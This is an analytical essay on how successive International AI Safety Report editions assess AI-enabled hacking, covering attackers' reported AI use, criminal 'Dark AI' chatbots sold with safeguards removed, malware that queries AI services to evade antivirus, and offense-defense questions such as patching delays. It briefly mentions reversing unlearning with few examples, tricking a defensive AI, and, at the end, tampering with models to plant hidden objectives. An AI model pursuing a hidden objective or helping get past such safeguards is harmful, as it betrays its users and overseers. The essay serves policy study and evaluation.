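The 2025 edition says that state-sponsored hacking groups had reportedly used AI to translate technical papers, analyse publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, research public protocols (such as those for satellite communications), write scripts, fix errors and work on ways to avoid detection. This list comes entirely from a Microsoft blog post. For the broader statement that such groups were exploring AI, the edition cites one additional source, a report by OpenAI.

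Microsoft published that post in February 2024, three months before the interim report, so some of the 2025 edition's evidence about real attackers was not new.

The First Key Update, from October 2025, says that state-linked and criminal groups "are actively using" AI to translate technical sources, analyse disclosed vulnerabilities, avoid detection and write code for hacking tools, citing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This is stronger wording than before, and the mention of criminals is new. Microsoft had described most of the rest 20 months earlier. Reports from three more companies make it more certain that attackers use AI in these ways, but they don't show that attackers had moved on to harder tasks.

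The same paragraph opens with the claim that performance in tests "is translating into real-world impacts". This is fair for defenders, because AI had found flaws in real programs and developers had fixed them, but it overstates the evidence about attackers. The tests had measured the ability to find flaws and break into systems, which isn't needed to translate a manual.

The update also attributes the shrinking time available to fix a disclosed vulnerability to AI. It describes AI's results in tests and in DARPA's competition for defensive systems, then says that "as a result" this time has shrunk to days in some cases. Showing in a competition that AI can find flaws doesn't explain why attackers have become faster. The 2026 edition is more careful and says AI was probably secondary to other factors in this trend.

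### The table of cases in the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition has a table of four kinds of threat: phishing and deepfakes, influence operations (campaigns to manipulate public opinion), the theft of data and passwords, and the development of new attacks. For each one, the table quotes sources on the trend between 2024 and 2025 and on attackers' use of AI, and gives a judgment on whether AI contributed to the trend.

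The table draws on 14 sources. Microsoft wrote two of them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google one each. Six come from security companies: CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Zscaler, Dragos, Check Point and Unit 42, which is part of Palo Alto Networks. The other three come from the World Economic Forum, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the European External Action Service, which is the EU's diplomatic service. Some of these sources appear only as evidence of a trend. The rest describe the following uses of AI:

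| Who used AI | What they used it for | Source | Did AI find or exploit a vulnerability? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers in general | Deceiving people (social engineering) | CrowdStrike | No |
| Fraudsters | Deepfake videos to get past identity checks | Fortinet | No |
| A set of accounts | Content for a covert influence operation | OpenAI | No |
| State-backed groups | Content for influence operations | Microsoft | No |
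| Foreign groups that manipulate information | Cheap false content in larger quantities | European External Action Service | No |
| A malware author | Programming the malware, with heavy reliance on Claude | Anthropic | No |
| Authors of a family of malware | Changing the malware's behaviour while it runs | Google | No |
| APT INC, a ransomware group | A data-destroying script, probably AI-written | CrowdStrike | No |
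| Criminals in general | Creating and improving the steps of a malware attack | Check Point | Not stated |
| Authors of a worm | AI-generated content in the attack | Unit 42 | Not stated |

None of these entries describes AI finding a vulnerability. Each quotation is a sentence or less from a longer publication, so the companies may have described more relevant cases elsewhere, but these are the examples the writers chose. The only two uses that come close in the rest of the section are the analysis of disclosed vulnerabilities and the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI looked for vulnerabilities and wrote exploits.

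An attacker who analyses a disclosed vulnerability can build an exploit from the announcement or the patch and use it against everyone who hasn't updated yet. If AI cut that work from two weeks to two days, for example, the attacker could reach more victims without discovering a new flaw. Microsoft's 2025 report, which the International AI Safety Report quotes in all four rows, describes attackers turning flaws into working exploits more quickly, but the quoted passage does not attribute this to AI.

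The writers also graded the evidence. They reported "confirmed use of AI systems in real operations" for phishing and influence operations, but only "indications" that AI can meaningfully help attackers with stealing data and developing attacks. Those indications are weaker than the "strong evidence" of use in the key-information box, and phishing is outside the section's stated scope. The strong evidence for hacking must therefore come mainly from the main text, where every source on state-backed groups is an AI developer's own report.

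The three sources without an asterisk in the table all concern phishing or influence operations. All eight sources for the two kinds of threat that involve hacking are companies.

The most unusual example, from Google, is malware that contacts an AI service while it runs to obtain new code that antivirus software is less likely to recognise. In the main text, Bengio and colleagues describe such malware as experimental and note that the AI provider can disrupt it by suspending the attacker's account. An attacker could avoid this by putting a model inside the malware, but Bengio and colleagues judged that current models were too large.

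### AI tools on criminal markets

Both the First Key Update and the 2026 edition claim that criminal AI products make attacks easier for people with little skill. The update cites a 2024 assessment by Europol, the EU's police agency, which reported a rise in malicious language models on the ordinary web and the dark web. The 2026 edition cites Anthropic and Google and refers to "pre-packaged AI tools and AI-generated ransomware" on underground marketplaces.

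These are different products. Criminals were selling ransomware before language models existed, and someone who buys finished ransomware doesn't need to use AI. In that case AI helps the seller, who may have lacked the skill to write it without AI.

An advertisement also doesn't show that a tool works or that anyone finds it useful. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas looked at what members of cybercrime forums write about AI. They searched an archive of these forums kept at the University of Cambridge and found 97,895 relevant discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of these, and one of them read more than 20,000 others.

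They found little evidence that AI had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. Until late 2024, developers advertised "Dark AI" products on most of the major forums. These were usually chatbots, such as WormGPT, whose sellers claimed to have removed the safeguards and often to have retrained the model for hacking. Many members asked for free access, but the forums had very little discussion of whether the products helped.

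Quality is hard to judge from the number of products on sale. Hughes and colleagues describe a 2023 study of 212 criminal AI services, which found that they relied on only eight underlying services. The study's researchers could use the services to generate basic exploit code, phishing emails and phishing websites. The results are old, and newer models may do better, although their safeguards have also changed.

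Beginners on the forums got little out of AI coding tools and preferred ready-made scripts. This makes sense because specialists were renting out attack tools, networks of infected machines and access to hacked systems long before ChatGPT, so beginners didn't need to know how to build them. Skilled criminals gained more from AI, mostly on ordinary programming jobs such as checking for errors. AI had the clearest effects on work that criminals had already automated, such as social media bots, manipulated search results and some romance scams.

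These findings conflict with the 2026 edition's statement that AI tools "lower the skill threshold" for attacks. The forum study is the better evidence on ordinary criminals because it covers three years of users' own discussions. But it leaves out state-sponsored groups and serious organised crime, and a criminal with a profitable new method has good reason not to post about it. These findings also come from discussions that predate the stronger models of 2026. In a later sample, which runs to July 2026, mentions of Claude rose rapidly early in the year, although many may concern ordinary programming.

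### What a company can see of an attack

Suppose a thief asks a chatbot to explain a published flaw in a clinic's booking software, then asks it for a program that copies files from a server. The AI company can read both requests and the answers, and it has whatever details the thief gave when opening the account. It can't see whether the thief got into the clinic, whether the program worked or whether the thief would have managed without it. It may not know the user is a thief, since a security tester could make the same requests. Each company sees only half of the work if the thief divides it between two companies' chatbots, and no AI company sees any of it if the thief runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

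The clinic's security company can find the program on the server and work out what it did, but it can't be sure from the code whether a person or a model wrote it. So CrowdStrike said only that a language model "likely" wrote the APT INC script.

Developers can see more of an attack when the attacker uses an AI agent, because the agent's commands and their results pass through the model. This is how Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign in detail.

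The Report's asterisk doesn't distinguish between AI developers and security companies, although they see different parts of an attack and have different interests. Hughes and colleagues write that security companies' reports are "far from objective", because the companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. They add that AI companies and security vendors generally don't publish the underlying data. An AI developer's incentives are more mixed, because when it reports an attacker it has caught, it shows that it is vigilant but also admits that its product helped the attacker.

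The companies' reports could therefore exaggerate the problem or miss much of it. Bengio and colleagues list frequent company reports of attempted misuse among the developments since the 2025 edition, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how fast misuse is growing. Companies will publish more cases if they search harder, even if the number of attackers stays the same.

### Why the writers did not blame AI for the rise in attacks

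The 2026 edition is cautious because better detection can also raise the number of recorded attacks, and trends can rarely be linked to AI with confidence from incident reports.

Hughes and colleagues mention a study that compared reports of cryptocurrency scams and abusive internet addresses before and after the release of ChatGPT. Both measures rose, but the timing alone can't show that ChatGPT was the cause. Recorded attacks can rise simply because defenders detect more of them. Suppose there are 2,000 attacks in each of two years, and better monitoring raises the share detected from half to 65%. The records would show an increase from 1,000 attacks to 1,300, or 30%, although the real number hadn't changed. If a powerful chatbot came out between the two years, a simple comparison would make it look responsible.

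The figures in the 2026 edition have the same limitation. Microsoft reported an 87% increase in ransomware and other destructive attacks, and Zscaler reported that the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families had risen by 92.7%. Neither figure separates attacks that used AI from those that did not. For phishing, the 2026 edition cites a 32% rise in "identity-based attacks", a category that also includes guessing passwords.

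Bengio and colleagues judged that AI played a limited part in the growth of data theft, but added that some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without it. Both statements can be true if those attackers account for a small share of data theft.

A firmer conclusion would require a count of attacks, adjusted for changes in detection, and a record of whether each attacker used AI and for which steps. Researchers would also need to estimate what would have happened without AI. They could look at what happens after an AI company closes a group's accounts. If that group's attacks slow down while those of similar groups continue as before, AI was probably making a difference. Researchers could also ask volunteers to break into a test network, giving AI to only half of them. This would measure how much AI adds to a person's ability, but not how many criminals use AI.

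No public source counts the attacks that used AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses the example of how many financial companies with at least 1,000 employees suffer a data breach each year because of an AI-enabled attack. No complete public data exists on such attacks or the resulting breaches for any period. The paper suggests combining partial sources instead, such as Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which includes cases from police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Breaches in the financial sector rose by about 40% between the two periods the paper compares. That figure covers the whole sector, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI-enabled attacks, and defenders were also using more AI by then.

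### Incident data from 2026

Governments gave stronger warnings in 2026 but did not publish the data needed to settle the question. In June, American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand officials warned that AI was "poised to supercharge" hacking, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026). This was a forecast, so it isn't evidence of how attackers had already used AI.

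In November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This report is better evidence because it describes attacks that had already happened, and the agency has no security product to sell. But AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in attacks overall, if attackers have switched from older software to AI agents. To rule that out, the agency would have to publish the total number of attacks for the same months and show that its ability to detect them had not changed.

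## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

Nobody has shown which side AI helps more, and the International AI Safety Report has left the question open since January 2025. Both attackers and defenders can use AI to find software flaws. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they have a working exploit, while defenders have to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. But defenders can examine their software before anyone else sees it and watch their own networks for intruders.

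The question is hard to answer partly because "helping attackers more" can mean several things. If AI doubled the number of successful break-ins but halved the total damage because victims recovered faster, attackers would gain by one measure and lose by the other. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists other measures, such as cost and the power to coerce an opponent. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, along with 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict. He considered how AI might change each one and concluded that there is "no single answer". He ran no experiments, and he calls his assessments preliminary. The First Key Update cites this paper where it describes the balance as unclear.

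### A hospital and its attackers

The 2025 International AI Safety Report stated that AI was likely to tip the balance towards attackers "only under specific conditions". It named two, either of which would be enough: AI might automate the tasks needed for an attack but not the matching defences, or attackers might have access to the most capable AI while some defenders did not.

Their example of unequal access is a hospital. It has little money for security and a network of old, mismatched systems, so it adopts AI defences slowly. A ransomware gang can start using a new model the day it comes out, while the hospital first has to find the money for a new tool, check that it won't interrupt patient care, and connect it to machines that weren't designed for it.

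The hospital could also lose out if it had the same AI as the gang, because the AI would automate most of the gang's work but little of the hospital's. If both used it to find a flaw in the software that stores laboratory results, the AI could then write an exploit for the gang. The hospital can't repair another company's software, so it would have to report the flaw, wait for a patch, test it and install it at a time when the laboratory could do without the system.

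The phrase "only under specific conditions" makes these cases sound rarer than they are. The 2025 edition also mentions small and medium-sized companies that can't afford AI defences, and electricity substations whose operators must follow strict rules before adopting new technology. Together these are a large share of all defenders. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, forecasts the same problem, a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't.

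An average over all defenders would hide this divide. A bank with good AI defences might become safer while the hospital became less safe, and criminals who only want a ransom can choose the hospital. However, Lohn argues that small organisations could gain the most from AI, because they have few security specialists and much of the work they neglect is time-consuming but not difficult. One standard American guide to securing information systems is almost 500 pages long. If AI could follow such instructions reliably, small organisations might become harder targets than large ones, since they have fewer systems to protect.

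The 2025 edition also argues that some defences are harder than the corresponding attacks. An attacker can choose how well to hide a malicious feature in a chip, and the defender has to find it without knowing what to look for. The edition's example, Stuxnet, doesn't fit well, because it was software that sabotaged industrial equipment, not a feature hidden in a chip. The edition found no public evidence that anyone had used AI to automate such attacks, and it notes that AI can also help chip designers find flaws.

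### Old code and slow patches

Even if AI caught every flaw in new code before its release, attackers could still search the code already in use. Much of that code predates capable AI tools and has never been checked with them. The 2025 edition warns of a "critical transition period" in which defenders check this older code for flaws while attackers use AI to look for the same ones.

Its example of slow patching is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. An attacker could send a server a short message with a false, much longer stated length and request the message back. The server didn't check the length, so it also returned whatever was next to the message in its memory, which could include passwords. The flaw had been in OpenSSL for about two years. A patch came out with the announcement, but many servers stayed exposed for weeks because their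 administrators were slow to install it.

Companies usually write a patch much faster than their customers install it, according to Lohn. Installing it may mean restarting a system that people depend on, and administrators have good reason to test it first because a bad update can do more harm than the flaw it fixes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses around the world.

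Because of this delay, defenders can be worse off even when AI speeds up work on both sides. In the invented example below, attackers learn of a flaw from the patch and build an exploit while a hospital tests and installs the patch.

| Effect of AI | Days from patch to exploit | Days from patch to installation | Days exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 14 | 40 | 26 |
| AI speeds up writing patches and exploits | 1 | 40 | 39 |
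| AI also speeds up testing and installation | 1 | 10 | 9 |

In the second row, it doesn't help the hospital if the software company wrote its patch in an hour instead of a week, because the attackers start work when the patch comes out. AI helps the hospital only when it shortens the hospital's part of the work. Lohn likewise expects AI to help defenders more by testing updates than by writing them.

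Calling this a "transition period" implies that it will end. That could happen if AI finds and repairs most of the flaws in old code, or if programmers use AI to rewrite old programs in safer languages. The US defence research agency DARPA is funding automatic translation of programs from C to Rust, a language that prevents memory errors like Heartbleed. Withers (2025), a researcher at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, is less hopeful about repairing flaws one at a time. He writes in *Tipping the Scales* that complex software contains an effectively inexhaustible number of flaws, so stronger tools will keep finding more. He thinks only a fundamental change in how people build software would alter this.

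### One flaw against many steps

The First Key Update says that an attacker may need only one critical flaw, while a defender has to find and fix all of them to guarantee security. But it also says that an attack usually takes several actions, and each one gives the defender a chance to notice it.

No defender can fix every flaw, but most need to fix only those an attacker is likely to find. It therefore matters a great deal whether a defender's AI system finds the same flaws as an attacker's.

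Lohn illustrates this with a strong defender that has found and dealt with a million possible weaknesses and a weak attacker that has found only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million, the attacker has a way in. If the defender has covered 99.9% of the weaknesses an attacker might find, and the attacker's thousand are a random sample of them, the chance that at least one is still open is about 63%. But if the stronger system always finds everything the weaker one does, the chance is zero.

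Withers treats this as an open question that researchers could test. Existing results suggest that weaker systems do find flaws that stronger ones miss. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the other six systems found 21 planted flaws that the best one missed, and in CWE-bench two agents repaired 28 flaws that the best one did not. These results favour attackers, although some systems in DARPA's final missed flaws because they crashed or ran out of time. A defender can also run several systems, at a higher cost.

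Finding a flaw is rarely enough for a successful attack. In Lohn's example, an intruder may have to get past a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and send data out without setting off an alarm for unusual behaviour. Heartbleed was an exception because the vulnerable servers were open to the public by design, and a single flaw gave access to other users' data. The First Key Update allows for such cases by saying that attackers "commonly" need to take several actions.

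AI could make these actions easier to detect. Security teams collect more data about their networks than they can read and throw much of it away, but an AI system could examine far more of it at any hour. Defenders can also run large models on their own computers, while an intruder who wants to use AI inside the victim's network must either use a model small enough to go unnoticed or exchange data with a computer elsewhere, which may reveal the attack. Defenders don't have this advantage when attackers search open-source code for flaws, because attackers can do that on their own machines.

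But AI also lets attackers try more often. If one attempt has a 2% chance of getting past every defence, 50 independent attempts have a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. To bring that overall chance back down to 2%, the defender would have to cut the chance for each attempt to about 0.04%. Real attempts aren't independent, since each failure can teach the defender how the attacker works and where the attack comes from. Defenders share this information, so attackers who repeat themselves also help the defenders of other networks.

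More autonomous AI could deprive defenders of one of their best clues. Intruders usually send instructions to the software they have planted, and defenders can detect this traffic. Withers cites the Russian attack through software made by SolarWinds, in which investigators used the attackers' communications to work out how far the breach had spread. An AI agent that made its own decisions inside the network would need fewer instructions. But it would still need somewhere to run, and a large model is hard to hide on a victim's computer.

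The AI Security Institute's tests can't yet show whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because its simulated networks had no defenders. But the NCSC found in November 2026 that attackers' AI tools were still easy to detect.

### Why an advantage for defenders might not last

Withers argues that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, because it lets them react faster and monitor much larger networks. His historical evidence is mostly about older forms of machine learning, such as programs that recognise malicious software. The evidence he cites on language models is mixed. Microsoft reported that its AI assistant made security staff faster and more accurate, but in March 2024 a senior security official at the US Department of Defense said he was "not seeing too many" uses. A July 2024 pilot study by the US cybersecurity agency CISA found that AI worked best as a supplement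 to existing tools for finding flaws. Both 2024 assessments predate the models that found hundreds of flaws in Firefox in 2026.

He then describes three developments that could reverse the advantage. One is the rising cost of running the most capable models. If a thorough search of one program costs $1,000, a company with 2,000 programs would pay $2 million to search them all, while an attacker can choose five and pay $5,000. Ordinary security software avoids this problem because running it on another machine costs almost nothing.

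Cost will probably matter less than this example suggests. Many companies use the same programs, so one search of OpenSSL can protect all of its users. Withers also notes that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold each year since 2020. In the AI Security Institute's hardest test, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a network at a median cost of $168. Many companies could afford to run such a test on their own networks before a criminal does, though they would still need people to fix the problems it found.

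The second development is the automation of whole attacks. Sophisticated operations can take months to prepare, which Withers gives as one reason cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI could prepare an attack in days, a government could time it to support a military operation, and the victim might have little chance to negotiate before the damage was done. In September 2025, Withers called a fully autonomous hacker speculative. The 2026 results make the idea much less speculative, but they don't show that defenders have lost ground overall.

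Unreliable AI could also favour attackers, since they can tolerate more mistakes. If an attacker's agent fails nine times out of ten, the one success may still make the effort worthwhile. A defensive system that wrongly shuts down one machine in ten would be unusable in a hospital. An attacker might even trick a defensive AI into locking out the hospital's own staff.

The 2026 edition says that defenders in critical sectors find AI tools hard to adopt because there are no standard methods for checking their quality, a constraint that attackers don't face. The 2025 edition stressed that some defenders couldn't afford AI, but the lack of standard methods also affects those who can. A hospital with enough money may still be unable to show that a tool is safe to use.

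The 2026 edition adds that the balance depends partly on choices about who gets access to models, what research gets funded and what standards apply when organisations use AI. If so, better measurements of AI alone can't settle the question. The edition also mentions rewriting large amounts of code to make it more secure, and AI agents that companies have announced for finding and fixing flaws. It doesn't repeat the two conditions from 2025 or mention Heartbleed.

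### Did AI shorten the time to patch?

The First Key Update, citing the NCSC's 2025 assessment, says AI has already cut the time to deal with a disclosed flaw to "days in some cases".

The NCSC wrote that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use by attackers had already narrowed to days, and forecast that AI would "almost certainly" narrow it further. It gave no cause for the earlier narrowing and mentioned AI only in the forecast. An NCSC press release from the same day also separates the earlier narrowing from the forecast about AI.

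Besides overstating what had already happened, the First Key Update weakened the NCSC's forecast. It says the time "will likely" fall further, although the NCSC had written "almost certainly". British intelligence analysts use "likely" to mean roughly 55 to 75% and "almost certainly" to mean 95% or more.

The same ranges help in reading the rest of the NCSC's assessment:

| NCSC forecast for the period to 2027 | Term used | Approximate probability |
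| --- | --- | --- |
| AI makes parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| AI further shortens the time from disclosure to exploitation | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| A divide opens between systems that keep pace and many that don't | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
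| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | Up to 5% |

The First Key Update quotes the NCSC as 95 to 100% confident that AI will make attackers more effective, but this could happen while defenders improve even more. The NCSC was much less certain that critical systems would become more vulnerable, and that forecast assumed that defenders would fail to adapt quickly enough.

Attackers were quick to use published flaws long before language models could help them. In 2017, someone leaked EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, and within a month criminals had built it into WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry appeared, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Withers notes that the time attackers needed to build an exploit from a patch had been falling for some years.

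The average time from disclosure to exploitation can also fall without attackers getting faster. Attackers exploit zero-days before they are disclosed, so the time for these flaws is zero or negative. Using more zero-days therefore lowers the average, even if attackers take as long as before to exploit public flaws. Lohn reports that attackers had begun to rely more on zero-days, possibly because defenders had become better at closing known gaps.

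AI could still shorten the time by speeding up the analysis of patches. An attacker can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the code. According to Withers, making this comparison and writing an exploit typically took days or weeks in 2025. If an AI system could do both in an hour, defenders would be under pressure to install patches automatically, without testing them first, which would increase the risk of another failure like CrowdStrike's.

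Defenders also have more patches to deal with. In May 2026, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that AI could uncover many flaws at once and cause a "patch wave", a surge of updates, according to ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026). A hospital that needs 40 days to test one patch may need much longer if 20 arrive in the same week.

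The evidence from later in 2026 doesn't yet show a matching surge in the exploitation of newly found flaws. In November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That count can miss unnoticed attacks, and many of the flaws were recent. It also doesn't measure how quickly attackers exploit flaws in general. The same month, the NCSC found that attackers' AI tools exploit only familiar weaknesses. That finding fits its 2025 forecast better, since it had expected more attacks on systems that lacked existing patches.

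### Restricting attackers without restricting defenders

A programmer who asks an AI model to find a flaw in a program and prove it is real makes the same request a thief would. If the AI company refuses both, the programmer may leave the flaw in place, but if it helps both, the thief may use the flaw before the programmer can fix it.

The 2026 edition calls this a central challenge for policymakers. Broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools and weaken national security. The 2025 edition also says that a country that restricts research on attacks may fall behind if others don't.

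Some requests are easier to identify as attack or defence. Lohn points out that moving a program to a safer language or adding a second login check helps only the defender, while damaging a computer so that it can't start, or secretly weakening its encryption, helps only the attacker. An AI company can refuse to write ransomware with little harm to most defenders, but refusing to look for flaws would harm them a great deal. The 2026 edition describes filters that recognise requests for malicious software. Even these filters can hinder security testers, who sometimes imitate such software to check a client's defences.

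The Second Key Update discusses removing dangerous knowledge from a model's training data. This seems to work better for complex tasks, such as developing weapons, than for simpler ones. It is hard to apply to hacking, because the knowledge a model needs to repair code includes much of what an attacker needs. The update also notes that limiting a model's abilities can conflict with its developer's commercial goals.

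Developers can instead limit who uses a model. Bengio and colleagues reviewed company safety frameworks that list restricted access and delayed release as possible responses to a dangerous capability, although many of the measures are voluntary. Withers suggests releasing powerful tools in phases, so that the maintainers of critical software can use them to find and fix flaws before everyone else has them. The 2026 edition reports that some developers had begun limiting certain products to organisations they had vetted.

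In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos on a large scale through Project Glasswing. Mozilla's fixes to Firefox that month show how defenders can benefit from getting access first. OpenAI put safeguards against hacking on the models it released to the public. But selective access can create the inequality that the 2025 edition warned about. A hospital outside the programme can't use the restricted model to search its own systems for vulnerabilities, and it benefits from its suppliers' searches only once it has installed their patches.

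Restricting access to a model gives defenders only a short head start. Bengio and colleagues found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models. Developers can try to make an open-weight model "unlearn" dangerous skills, but researchers have reversed this with fewer than 100 training examples. Once an open-weight model matches the hacking ability Mythos had in April 2026, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos will no longer keep that level of skill from attackers.

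Maintainers are unlikely to have repaired everything by then. Between late May and early November 2026, Anthropic disclosed 3,491 more flaws to open-source projects, while the number it knew to be patched rose by 532, or about 100 a month. At that rate, the 4,458 flaws still open in November would take nearly four years to fix. This estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch and some of its reports are duplicates or don't describe real vulnerabilities. Even if the work took a quarter as long, it would take most of another year.

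## Where did the experts disagree?

The experts disagreed about how fast AI will improve, how soon it could cause serious harm and what its test scores mean. The editions seldom attribute views to particular people, and the published cyber sections contain no dissent by a named person. Readers have to look in contributors' other publications to find their individual positions on hacking.

### How a Panel member can object

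Under the UK government's 2024 principles, the writers must explain where and why experts in the field disagree, and present the debate objectively. When members of the Expert Advisory Panel object to a draft and can't reach consensus, Bengio decides. The members then see a near-final version and can ask to have any remaining objection noted in it.

Under the principles, only Panel members have this option. Writers, senior advisers and company reviewers can comment on drafts, but an adviser who thought the cyber section was wrong would have to say so elsewhere. The procedures formally applied only to the first report (the interim report and the 2025 edition), but the government's page on the Panel, updated in July 2025 for the next report, also allows for dissenting views.

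Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, was the only person to use the option in May 2024. Bengio included a page of "differing views" in the interim report, and both entries were Seoighe's. He found the report's tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for future reports to cover more on education, democracy and human rights. He did not mention cyberattacks, and his complaint about tone hardly fits the cyber section, which mainly found a lack of substantial evidence.

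Neither full edition has a page of differing views, and the cyber sections of both editions and the First Key Update contain no dissenting footnotes. Some nominees may still have disagreed. A nominee who objected to a phrase may have persuaded the writers to change it or decided that the point wasn't worth a public footnote. The comments on drafts are not public, so nobody outside the process can tell.

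The contributors acknowledged disagreements in general terms. In both the interim report and the 2025 edition, they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues described "a high degree of convergence" on core findings, although contributors still disagreed about the pace of progress, the severity of the risks and the adequacy of safeguards. The experts may have come to agree more, but the group had also changed, and the 2026 edition covered fewer subjects they could disagree about.

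### Decades away or a few years?

The widest disagreement appears in the key findings of the 2025 edition, where Bengio and the writing group listed AI-enabled hacking alongside biological attacks, large-scale effects on jobs and loss of control over AI. They wrote that some experts thought such risks were "decades away", while others thought AI could cause "societal-scale harm within the next few years".

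The range from a few years to decades can't show how far apart the experts were on cyberattacks, because it covered several risks together. An expert could expect serious cyberattacks within a year and loss of control only after 2050, or never. The conclusion repeated the statement with a different list of risks, which included unemployment, terrorism and loss of control but not hacking. Probably few experts placed all AI-enabled hacking decades away, since the same edition reported that attackers were beginning to use AI.

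The 2025 edition is more specific about how experts disagreed over loss of control. Some considered it implausible within the next several years, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. The cyber section doesn't set out opposing views in this way.

According to the interim report, experts often disagreed because they had different expectations about how quickly AI would improve, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well those measures would work.

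Two experts could agree that a model will soon be able to turn a newly released patch into an exploit within an hour, and still make very different forecasts about ransomware. One might expect hospitals to install patches automatically by then, while the other expects them to keep taking 40 days. A survey of how quickly hospitals install patches might settle their disagreement, but more tests of the model wouldn't.

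### How fast would AI improve?

In May 2024, some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The 2025 edition attributes much of this disagreement to different views on scaling, or training models with more data and computing power. Experts disagreed about whether scaling would overcome AI's remaining weaknesses, including unreliability at "executing extended tasks on computers".

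This matters for hacking because breaking into a network and stealing data is a long task on computers. Someone who expected scaling to fix the problem had reason to expect autonomous attacks sooner, while someone who thought the weakness was more fundamental could accept every published test result and still expect attacks to require people for years.

In his note at the front of the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that OpenAI's o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach.

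In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues presented four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement, and did not choose between them. Later in 2026, AI agents completed long attacks on simulated networks without human help. The experts who had expected rapid progress were right about this one ability. This doesn't show that they were right about scaling, because developers had also changed how they train models and how much computing power the models use to answer.

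### What does a test score mean?

The First Key Update, which the UK government published in October 2025, describes a debate about whether AI models reason or mainly match patterns they have seen before. The sceptics could point to a study in which models failed at problems above a certain complexity, even with enough computing power. In another study, scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. Models also showed signs of having memorised parts of a popular programming test, reproducing up to 35% of the problem text word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other tests.

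The evidence on the other side was that models had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. The update leaves open whether the models' flaws would limit what they could do in practice.

None of these studies was about hacking. In hacking, whether a model reasons or only matches patterns matters less for judging past results, because an exploit that opens a database works either way. But it does matter for predictions, because a model that only matched patterns would do well against common mistakes and badly against unfamiliar ones.

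The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The NCSC found that attackers' AI tools exploit only familiar weaknesses, as a sceptic would expect, although attackers may not have been using the best models. Anthropic's models found hundreds of flaws in programs that specialists had searched for years. Those flaws could be new examples of old kinds of mistakes, so they don't settle the argument about reasoning, but they do show that a model can already be very useful to a hacker.

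According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, Bengio argued at a session with digital ministers for assessing risk one capability at a time, because a model can be strong at one task and weak at another. A model that fails to count the objects in a picture, for example, might still be able to find a flaw in a web server.

### Disagreement or missing evidence?

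If a report says it "remains unclear" whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, the experts may all agree that nobody has measured this, or they may disagree, with some saying AI helps attackers more and others saying it helps defenders more.

The reason given for an uncertainty often shows whether experts disagree or evidence is missing. The 2026 edition, for example, describes the effect of AI on the scale and severity of attacks as uncertain because cause and effect are hard to establish. In this case evidence is missing, and the report mentions no group of experts who claim to know the answer.

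| What was uncertain | Publication | Disagreement or missing evidence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How likely AI-enabled hacking was to become a serious risk | Interim report | Disagreement, partly about how society would respond |
| Whether serious harm was years or decades away | 2025 edition | Disagreement, but about several risks at once |
| Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more | 2025 edition, First Key Update and 2026 edition | Mostly missing evidence; arguments for both sides, but no named camps |
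| Whether high scores reflect genuine reasoning | First Key Update | Disagreement about how to interpret results |
| Whether AI has made attacks more frequent or severe | 2026 edition | Missing evidence |
| Whether security measures can prevent tampering with AI systems | 2026 edition | Disagreement |

The last row describes the only open dispute between researchers in the 2026 cyber section, which concerns attacks on AI systems. Someone who tampers with a model during its development might give it a hidden objective that serves a small group. Some researchers argue this danger will grow, because a more capable model could pursue such an objective in more sophisticated ways and the tampering could be hard to detect. Others believe security measures will be enough. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether an outsider could do this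 to a company's model.

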